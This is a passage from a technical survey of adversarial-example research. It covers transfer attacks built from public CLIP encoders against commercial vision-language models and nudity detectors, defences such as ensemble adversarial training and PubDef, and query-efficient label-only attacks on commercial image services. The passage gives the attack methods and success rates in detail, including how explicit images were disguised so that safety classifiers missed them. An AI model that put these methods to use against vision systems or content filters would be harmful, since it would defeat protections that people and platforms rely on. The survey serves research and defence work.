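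These explanations are compatible. Shared features help explain why models have similar boundaries, while alignment and complexity affect how well a particular attack exploits that similarity. An attacker cannot use any of them to reliably calculate the transfer rate for an unknown target.

### Public encoders against closed vision-language models

In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used these old methods against commercial vision-language models in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. Such a model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, whereas a plain classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on the question and on how the researchers judge the answer.

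The substitutes were several public CLIP encoders. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and its training gives an image and a matching caption similar embeddings. The attack makes an altered image x resemble a target image or phrase t as closely as possible in all the encoders f₁ to fₖ:

maximise Σᵢ cos(fᵢ(x), fᵢ(t)), with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x₀ is the original image. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD for 15,000 steps with random image transformations, usually with a budget of 8/255. They deliberately avoided newer attacks, to show what an attacker could do with basic tools.

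One test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, altered to match the text "fake news". Six models were then asked whether the pictures were authentic, five times each. Another test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine, for a total of 90 pairings.

| Model | Called the event fake | Failed to name the real person | Named the chosen person |
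|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

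As in 2016, making a model miss the right answer was much easier than making it give a chosen wrong one. Success depended heavily on the perturbation budget, and at 4/255 almost none of the face images led a model to name the chosen person. The attack also fooled systems closer to ordinary classifiers. Two commercial nudity detectors had flagged ten explicit pictures with more than 98% average confidence. After Zhang and colleagues altered the pictures to resemble dolls or teddy bears, both detectors classified them as neutral with about 91% confidence.

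The attack worked less well on images with prominent text, which the models can read. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255. The attack failed on every model when the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, so they had to alter the text as well. They also chose the original and target images by hand, and an attentive viewer can see some of the changes. However, a real attacker could test many images privately and publish only the ones that work.

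Later papers have tested related attacks rather than repeating these experiments. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) reports an average success rate of 81.4% on leading models with three substitutes. Its attack did better with one substitute than the older FOA-Attack did with three (46.2%). *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 image pairs and improved on the best earlier attack by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) showed examples that misled GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5, but it uses models' responses to guide the attack, so it isn't purely transfer-based.

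Other results are much weaker. *JECA^2* (2026) attacked models that detect forged images. Its examples transferred to closed general-purpose models only 11.9% to 18.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) explored altering images to protect exercises from AI cheating. It combined MI-FGSM with random cropping and resizing, but five GPT models gave the chosen response at most 8.7% of the time on average.

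The tasks may explain much of this difference. Zhang and colleagues note that image changes which make a model see the wrong thing tend to transfer consistently, because they act on basic visual representations that many models share. Images meant to make a model follow hidden instructions or break its rules transfer unreliably.

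## Ensemble adversarial training and other defences against transfer

To resist transfer-based attacks, a defender has to change the labels the target model gives to adversarial examples. The obvious way is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Running a strong attack on every training image takes a lot of computation, so researchers working on ImageNet first used single-step attacks on the model being trained. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this can mask the model's gradient while the model still misclassifies adversarial examples.

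### A second way to lower the loss

In single-step adversarial training, the defender builds an FGSM example on the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. The aim is a low loss everywhere within the budget. However, the weights also determine where FGSM ends up, so training can succeed in another way, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum:

loss(x_FGSM) ≪ max loss(x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

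The loss at the FGSM point is low because the gradient points toward a harmless perturbation, even though harmful perturbations still exist elsewhere within the budget.

A small ripple is enough to do this to the two-input classifier. Let

z = 3a − 2b − 0.05 sin(100(a − 0.5)),

with the angle in radians. The ripple never changes z by more than 0.05, so the decision boundary hardly moves. But at (0.5, 0.4) it changes the slope for a from 3 to −2. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM now raises a and ends at (0.7, 0.6), where the loss is 0.35, compared with 0.40 at the starting point. The classifier still gives (0.3, 0.6) the label B. The masked twin's computed gradient was zero, whereas this one is large and points the wrong way.

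Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with single-step adversarial examples. One signed step towards the least likely class produced 19% of the loss that an iterated attack did on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained network, although the average gradient there was larger (0.17 against 0.10).

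With a budget of 16/256, the single-step attack gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 26.6%, only slightly above its 22.0% on clean images. The same attack computed on an ordinary Inception v4 raised the network's error rate to 36.3%. Athalye and colleagues later listed a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one among the warning signs of gradient masking. Examples built on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other models, producing an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples built on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, in addition to any resistance the network had learned.

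### A random step before the gradient

If the gradient misleads only very close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM does this with a random step of size α:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise),  x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ loss(x′)).

On the rippled classifier with α = 0.03, the random step moves a to 0.47 or 0.53, where the classifier's slope is about 8. The second step, of 0.17, then correctly lowers a and raises b. The label changes for three of the four possible random steps.

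The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images for the version that targets the least likely class, with α equal to half the budget.

| White-box attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3, single-step training | Inception ResNet v2, single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

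On the adversarially trained Inception v3, replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the image was a worse first step than a random direction. This was not true of Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, but the random step still nearly doubled its error rate.

### When masking sets in

To find when the gradient becomes misleading, Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked the ratio of the loss on adversarial examples to the loss on the same images unaltered. A ratio below 1 means the attack makes the image easier to classify, as on the rippled classifier, where the ratio is about 0.88. In single-step training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first and fell below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. As it started to fall, the loss on adversarial examples from a separate, ordinary network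 started to rise. In multi-step training, the ratio levelled off and stayed high.

Vivek and Babu attribute the weakness of single-step adversarial training to overfitting to its adversarial examples. They apply dropout after every nonlinear layer and reduce the dropout rate as training proceeds. They report that this makes models trained on single-step examples about as robust as those trained on multi-step examples.

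Researchers now call the sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network still resisted FGSM, the attack used in training, so a defender who monitored only that attack would have missed the collapse.

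Random starts are one way to prevent the collapse, though early evidence was discouraging. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on R+FGSM examples was more than 90% accurate against that attack but only 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of PGD. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that FGSM training with random starts can avoid catastrophic overfitting, and later methods adapt the step size or keep gradients aligned within the budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm that determines the training step. With a noisy start and a consistency term, its method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, but the defender has to check it with a multi-step attack throughout training.

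### Examples from models that cannot change

Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy was to take some of the training examples from other models. Ensemble adversarial training works as follows:

1. Choose several trained networks and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch of training images, pick a source at random, either one of the frozen networks or the network being trained.
3. Replace half the images in the batch with single-step adversarial examples built on that source.
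4. Update only the network being trained, using the correct labels for all the images.

The new network's weights have no effect on the examples from the frozen sources. If the substitute 2a − 1.5b is a source, it supplies the point (0.3, 0.6) whether or not the classifier being trained has a ripple. Training can lower the loss at that point only by making class A more likely there.

A theorem published with the method bounds a network's error on a future transfer attack, provided the network is robust to the attacks used in training and the new attack is not "much stronger" on average. It builds on earlier results about models that train on several data sources and face a new one. The theorem does not cover the case a defender should worry about, in which someone invents a much stronger attack.

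Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet. Two were Inception v3 networks, which later papers call Inc-v3-ens3 and Inc-v3-ens4. Inc-v3-ens3 used an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet as frozen sources, and Inc-v3-ens4 added Inception ResNet v2. The third network, IncRes-ens, was an Inception ResNet v2 with two frozen sources, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2.

The attackers used four sources: an Inception v4, two ResNets, and all three networks together. Running each of five attacks on each source gave 20 transfer attacks. The table shows each network's error rate under the most damaging one, with a budget of 16/256.

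| Network | Clean images | White-box single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, trained on its own examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on its own examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
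| IncRes-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The most damaging transfer attack raised the error rate of IncRes-ens only 6.8 percentage points above its clean error rate. Adding a third frozen source model barely helped the Inception v3 networks against transfer attacks, and it made them much weaker against the white-box single-step attack because fewer training examples came from the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from generating examples independently of the model being trained, and that the variety of source models mattered less.

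Tramèr and colleagues did not claim robustness to white-box attacks. Iterated attacks and the randomised single step caused about as many errors on the ensemble-trained network as on the network trained only on its own adversarial examples. They called black-box security a more tractable goal, and left defending against attackers who can query the model for later work. Their test attacks were also fairly weak. Adversarial examples crafted on all three held-out networks together transferred no better than those crafted on each network separately, although Liu and colleagues had found ensemble attacks very effective.

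### The 2017 competition

A competition at NIPS 2017 (the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS), organised by Google Brain and hosted by Kaggle, tested the defence against other people's attacks. Teams submitted programs that either altered images (attacks) or classified them (defences). The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished images, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and then ran every defence on the results. Attackers could not query the defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy across the attacks.

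IncRes-ens came first among 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. Its accuracy on the unaltered images was 97.9%, because the organisers had chosen easy ones. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the final entries used it. The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports these results:

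| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL: a learned denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim: random resizing and padding before IncRes-ens | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes: random changes before IncRes-ens | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | IncRes-ens alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning team trained its denoisers to restore the features that a classifier computes from the clean image, with less emphasis on individual pixels. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the entry, which averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of the classifiers had undergone ensemble adversarial training.

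The ranking rewarded defences that did well against typical attacks. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted, so a defence that failed completely against one of them lost at most 0.7 points. A real attacker would use the attack that works. Even the defence with the best worst-case result, 53.6%, misclassified almost half the images under one attack.

The competition was also a poor test of pure transfer, because anyone could download IncRes-ens and attack it directly. This probably explains its 1.9%. The untargeted version of the attack that won both attack tracks used all three ensemble-trained networks as substitutes. Attackers still did not know what each team had added to the public network, so the second-placed entry did well with random resizing and padding. That defence later failed against attackers who knew about it.

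### Better transfer attacks

The winning attack was the momentum method MI-FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* on 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, with a budget of 16/255. Examples built on a single ordinary network fooled IncRes-ens at most 15.7% of the time. They then held back one ensemble-trained network at a time and attacked six others together, including the remaining two ensemble-trained ones. The resulting examples fooled the held-back network on 37.6% of images for Inc-v3-ens3, 40.3% for Inc-v3-ens4 and 23.3% for IncRes-ens. Without momentum, the same iterated attack fooled them on 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%.

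*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) added random resizing and padding to the attack. The average success rate against the three best competition defences and three other networks was 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

A larger improvement came from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They noticed that ordinary networks rely on similar parts of an image, while defended networks rely on different parts. A change tuned to one ordinary network's exact gradient may therefore miss what a defended network uses. Their attack looks for a change that also works when the image shifts by a few pixels. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, this would take 225 gradients per step. But networks respond almost identically to a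 slightly shifted image, so the attacker can compute one gradient and blur it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ loss(x)),

where W is a 15×15 grid of weights and ∗ means taking a weighted average around each pixel. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 2. Plain FGSM lowers the middle pixel. An equal average of the three is about 1.3, so the blurred version raises it along with its neighbours. The resulting changes are smoother and depend less on the substitute's fine detail.

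When combined with momentum and random resizing, the attack needed only four ordinary networks as substitutes. It fooled the winning denoiser on 82.6% of images and random resizing and padding on 81.4%. Its average success rate across eight defences was 82%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reported better results with two substitute networks.

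| Attack | Substitutes | Inc-v3-ens3 | Inc-v3-ens4 | IncRes-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 2017 | Four ordinary networks and two ensemble-trained ones | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Blurred gradients, momentum and resizing, 2019 | Four ordinary networks | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| Multi-scale transformations, 2025 | Two ordinary networks | 92.5% | 92.2% | 83.5% |

The rows come from different papers and test images, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall change is too large to be explained by these mismatches. The 2019 attack did not use the target, its scores or any defended network, so it is the kind of attack that ensemble adversarial training was meant to stop.

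A low transfer rate is weak evidence of a good defence. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a basic attack on four substitute convolutional networks fooled the winning denoiser on 63.0% of images, an adversarially trained network on 43.4% and DiffPure on 20.6%. It fooled an undefended vision transformer on only 32.2%. The transformer probably did well because its architecture differs so much from the substitutes', and an attacker who included a transformer among them would probably do better.

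### Ensembles whose members err differently

A defender can also run several networks and average their outputs. According to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), many researchers have tried to make the networks dissimilar, so that an adversarial example transfers to only a few of them. A 2019 approach trains the networks so that their gradients point in opposite directions.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which encourages an ensemble's members to predict the correct label but assign different probabilities to the wrong ones. ADP takes each member's vector of predicted probabilities, removes the entry for the correct class and scales the remaining vector to length 1. It measures diversity as det(MᵀM), where the columns of M are these scaled vectors. This is the squared volume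 they span.

Suppose two members give two wrong classes the probabilities (0.08, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.08). The scaled vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the diversity is 1 − 0.96² = 0.08. If one member gives (0.1, 0) and the other (0, 0.1), the diversity is 1, the highest possible value. Training minimises

Σ cross-entropy of each member − α · H − β · log(diversity),

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect on the best solution without the entropy term, because every member can simply give the correct class a probability of 1.

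On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three small ResNets trained this way was 48.4% accurate under PGD with a budget of 0.01, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher too, and adversarial examples transferred less well between its members.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reduced the 48.4% accuracy to zero without any special technique. The original PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so from a random start near one edge of the permitted range it could not reach the other edge. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three restarts to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining images cut it to 0%.

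The original results already looked odd, because with a budget of 0.02 the diverse ensemble appeared more robust than an ensemble with PGD adversarial training (30.4% against 27.8%). The paper tested many attacks, but three of them (BIM, PGD and a momentum version) are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. Two other ensemble defences did no better under re-evaluation. One that gives each member a different two-way classification task fell from 57% to below 5% with a budget of 0.031, and one that mixes networks of different numerical precision fell to 1.5%.

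These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. An attacker who can differentiate the average output doesn't need an example built on one member to transfer to the others. Diversity might still help against an attacker who has only a substitute model, but the evidence is mixed. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) used public substitute models to test two later ensemble methods, DVERGE and TRS, each combined with adversarial training. Their worst-case accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 59.6% and 66.7%, both below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, TRS beat the single network by 39.1% to 32.8%.

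*Learning from Peers* (2025) argues that earlier methods either force all ensemble members to share one optimiser or let each member fix only its own weaknesses. Its method gives each member a separate optimiser but a loss that depends on the whole ensemble. The paper reports that adversarial examples transfer less between members than with the older methods.

### Training only against public models

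PubDef defends against a more limited attacker, who can download any public model for the task and run any known transfer attack on it, but cannot train a model or make many queries. Sitawarin and colleagues expect the company to keep its weights secret and to block query-based attacks by other means.

If the attacker must choose from a finite list of pairings of a public model with an attack, the defence can be treated as a game between attacker and defender. In a small version with four public models, a defender who trained four separate networks, one against each public model, and mixed them optimally would get 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained against all four public models got between 90.4% and 96.3%.

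PubDef therefore trains one network. Its method is close to ensemble adversarial training, but it uses multi-step PGD examples and takes none from the network being trained. The defender can make all the examples in advance, so 50 epochs take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues also choose source models differently, sorting public models into four groups by training method: normal training, or training against L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks, or image corruption such as blur. They use one model from each group on CIFAR-10, but leave out the L2 group on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because few such models are public.

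They tested PubDef with 11 attacks on each of 24 public models, or 264 combinations, and reported accuracy under the worst one.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: attacked | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
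| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef had trained against only three or four of the 264 combinations. Its worst accuracy on the others was 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. Training against all 24 models raised robustness by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. But leaving out the corruption-trained source on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points. This may explain why Tramèr and colleagues, whose frozen networks all had ordinary training, gained so little from a third source.

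PubDef offers little protection against attacks outside its assumed threat model. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to zero, and 1,000 queries with Square Attack reduce it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to the inputs raises accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8% but lowers clean accuracy to 88.9%. An adversarially trained network with the same noise is almost as accurate under attack (78.9%) but less accurate on clean images (85.0%).

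PubDef's weakest assumption is that attackers will not train their own substitute model. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could do so, perhaps using the target to label the data, as Papernot and colleagues had done with a few thousand queries. Sitawarin's team also tested PubDef against attacks from only three combinations of public models. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy under the best of these attacks, which was weaker than the best attack from a single model, but the team left more sophisticated ensemble attacks for future work.

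*Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models make better substitutes for transfer attacks. How robust they are may matter less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and found that the ranking did not significantly affect how well examples built on them transferred. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that related defences share weaknesses, so an attacker can use one defended system as a substitute for its whole family. A company that relied on PubDef would therefore have good reason to keep its old versions secret as well as the current one.

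## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Defences that mask gradients or return misleading scores leave a model's labels unchanged, so they cannot stop an attack that uses only labels. These decision-based attacks once needed more than a million queries per image, but recent ones often need fewer than a hundred.

### Same labels, same adversarial examples

Whether an altered input is an adversarial example depends on the label the model predicts for it, not on gradients or scores, so two models that give every input the same label have the same adversarial examples. A label-only attack that makes the same random choices on both models submits the same queries, gets the same answers and ends at the same image.

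An attacker starting at (0.5, 0.4) on the two-input classifier z = 3a − 2b needs one point labelled B, such as (0, 1). z falls from 0.7 to −2 along the straight line to that point and crosses zero near (0.37, 0.56). The attacker can find the crossing by binary search. The midpoint, (0.25, 0.7), is labelled B, so the crossing lies in the first half of the line. The point a quarter of the way along, (0.375, 0.55), is labelled A, so the crossing lies in the second quarter. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

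The masked twin, which multiplies z by 100, returns the same ten labels, so the attacker finds the same point. The rounding that stopped FGSM does not affect this search. The L2 change of 0.203 is close to the smallest possible change of 0.194, partly by luck. In an image with thousands of values, a line towards an arbitrary image usually crosses the boundary only after an obvious change, so the attacker has to look for a better direction.

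### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack to improve a bad starting point step by step:

1. **Start with an adversarial image.** For an untargeted attack, pick every pixel value at random until the model gives a wrong label. For a targeted attack, use any image that the model assigns to the chosen class.
2. **Step sideways.** Add a small random change, then adjust the result so that its distance from the original image stays the same.
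3. **Step inwards.** If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original.
4. **Accept or reject.** Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back and try another random change.
5. **Adjust the step sizes.** Where the boundary is nearly straight, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, shrink the sideways step, and otherwise enlarge it. Shrink the inward step if it fails too often. The attack ends when the inward step is almost zero.

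Suppose the attack has reached (0.37, 0.556), just inside region B and 0.203 from the original. A sideways step to (0.40, 0.577) gets the label A, so the attack rejects it. A step to (0.344, 0.53) gets the label B. Moving 2% closer to the original then gives (0.347, 0.527), which is still in B and 0.199 from the original.

#### Comparison with gradient-based attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient-based attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The table gives the median squared L2 change divided by the number of input values, so a smaller value means a better attack.

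| Untargeted attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack found the smallest changes on CIFAR-10 and the second smallest on the other four networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack probably could have done better, since it ran with its default settings and found larger changes than DeepFool, which needs much less computation, on four of the five networks. In targeted attacks, Carlini–Wagner found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack on all three networks tested, including CIFAR-10 (3.0×10⁻⁵ against 3.3×10⁻⁵) and VGG-19 (5.7×10⁻⁶ against 9.9×10⁻⁶).

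Because the Boundary Attack sees only the predicted label, it needs many more passes through the network than gradient-based attacks do. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes. That last figure is for running the attack until it stops improving. By then, the changes on ResNet-50 were typically 0.08 of one brightness step, so small that rounding to whole steps in an ordinary image file would mostly erase them. An attacker who only wants a change that people can't see can stop far earlier.

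#### Distilled networks and a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, which masks the gradient by saturating the softmax. FGSM failed completely on these networks, but the Boundary Attack's median squared change rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST, and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 13 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-10.

The larger CIFAR-10 figure is consistent with the argument from identical labels, because a distilled network is trained separately and so has a slightly different boundary from the ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner's attack also needed larger changes on distilled CIFAR-10 networks, so distillation may have moved the boundary a little farther from the inputs. The increase is still tiny compared with the near-total protection that FGSM's failure suggested.

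The trial had mixed results on Clarifai's two models, which recognised more than 500 brands and more than 10,000 celebrities respectively. An attack succeeded if the model returned a different name or none. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the squared change was about 10⁻⁷, as small as on ImageNet networks. For most images, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness steps, and some of the altered pictures looked slightly noisy. Brendel and colleagues showed five examples per model and gave no success rate, so the trial shows that the attack can work on a closed service but not how reliably.

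### Learning from rejected steps

The Boundary Attack throws away every rejected step, although a rejection also tells the attacker something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer to estimate a direction. Each round of their attack has three steps:

1. Use binary search between the current adversarial image and the original to reach a point x on the boundary.
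2. Query n random points close to x and compute

   ĝ = (1/n) Σⱼ φ(x + r·uⱼ) · uⱼ,

   where uⱼ is a random direction of length 1, r is a small radius, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
3. Move from x in the direction ĝ, halving the step until the label is wrong.

At the boundary point (0.37, 0.556), raising a slightly gives the label A, so this direction gets a minus sign and contributes (−1, 0). Raising b gives B and contributes (0, 1). Based on these two results, the attacker should lower a and raise b. With many random directions, the average points along (−3, 2), perpendicular to the boundary. The same calculation would be useless at the original image, because labels flip only near the boundary, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) notes.

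The table shows the median L2 change on 100 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump also has an L-infinity version, which uses only the signs of ĝ. On CIFAR-10, it found adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to do the same.

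### From thousands of queries to dozens

One way to save queries is to search fewer dimensions. QEBA, a 2020 successor to HopSkipJump, draws its random directions from a restricted set, such as smooth patterns. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, measured an average L2 change on Inception-v4 of 11.65 for HopSkipJump and 3.66 for QEBA after 10,000 queries. Their own attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum, which by itself did not help on this network (9.30, against 8.79 for the older Sign-OPT) but did help on a Swin Transformer (7.21, against 9.90 for Sign-OPT). On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT reached 3.92 with a smaller search space and 3.05 with gradients from two substitute models instead, though those gradients give the attacker more information than labels alone.

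For L-infinity budgets, RayS needs no gradient estimates. It raises or lowers every input value by the same amount and searches for the pattern of increases and decreases that changes the label with the smallest change. On the two-input classifier, raising both inputs never produces the label B, while lowering a and raising b reaches the boundary at a change of 0.14. RayS then tries lowering both by 0.14, gets the label A, and discards that pattern after one query. On images, it flips the direction of the change for large blocks of pixels first, then for smaller ones.

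Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved the starting pattern with DPAttack, which derives it from the frequencies present in the image without using any queries. DPAttack then flips neighbouring pixels as a group when they have the same sign. They tested it on 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. ADBA is a faster variant of RayS.

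| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 200 | Within 1,000 | Within 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The HopSkipJump figures look too low. Its designers measured a median change of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half the images should have been within the budget by then, but Liu and colleagues report only 21.0%. DPAttack's results are striking even without this comparison. Its successful attacks took an average of 180 queries and a median of 39, while Square Attack, which uses the scores, averaged 73 on the same architecture with the same budget. The 2022 estimate that label-only attacks need thousands of queries and score-based ones dozens is therefore out of date for untargeted attacks of this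 size, and hiding the scores protects a service much less than it used to.

DPAttack also changed the top label on four commercial image-labelling services, with success rates of 75% on Tencent's, 90% on Baidu's and 100% on Google's and Imagga's. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average.

Targeted attacks are still much harder, partly because the attacker must first find a direction that leads to the chosen class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image of that class, makes rotated, cropped or recoloured copies, and tests the direction towards each copy with a single query. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 81.0% of images, compared with 69.5% for the best rival and 51.8% for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet it succeeded on only 40.2%, even with a budget of 0.2, which lets every value change by up to 51 brightness steps. Using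 thirty example images of the target class instead of one raised this to 77.4%.

### Testing the claim about simple defences

The 2017 claim that label-only attacks resist simple defences is best supported for gradient masking. With perturbations limited to 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of MNIST images against a distilled network after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000.

Robust training does hinder these attacks, because it changes the labels the network predicts. Against an adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images with the same budget and 50,000 queries, though BIM, which had the gradients, succeeded on even fewer (7.4%). GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.0% to 5.7% when the network was adversarially trained. DPAttack, which is untargeted, had success rates of 21.0% on a robust CIFAR-10 network and 48.5% on a robust ImageNet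 network within 1,000 queries.

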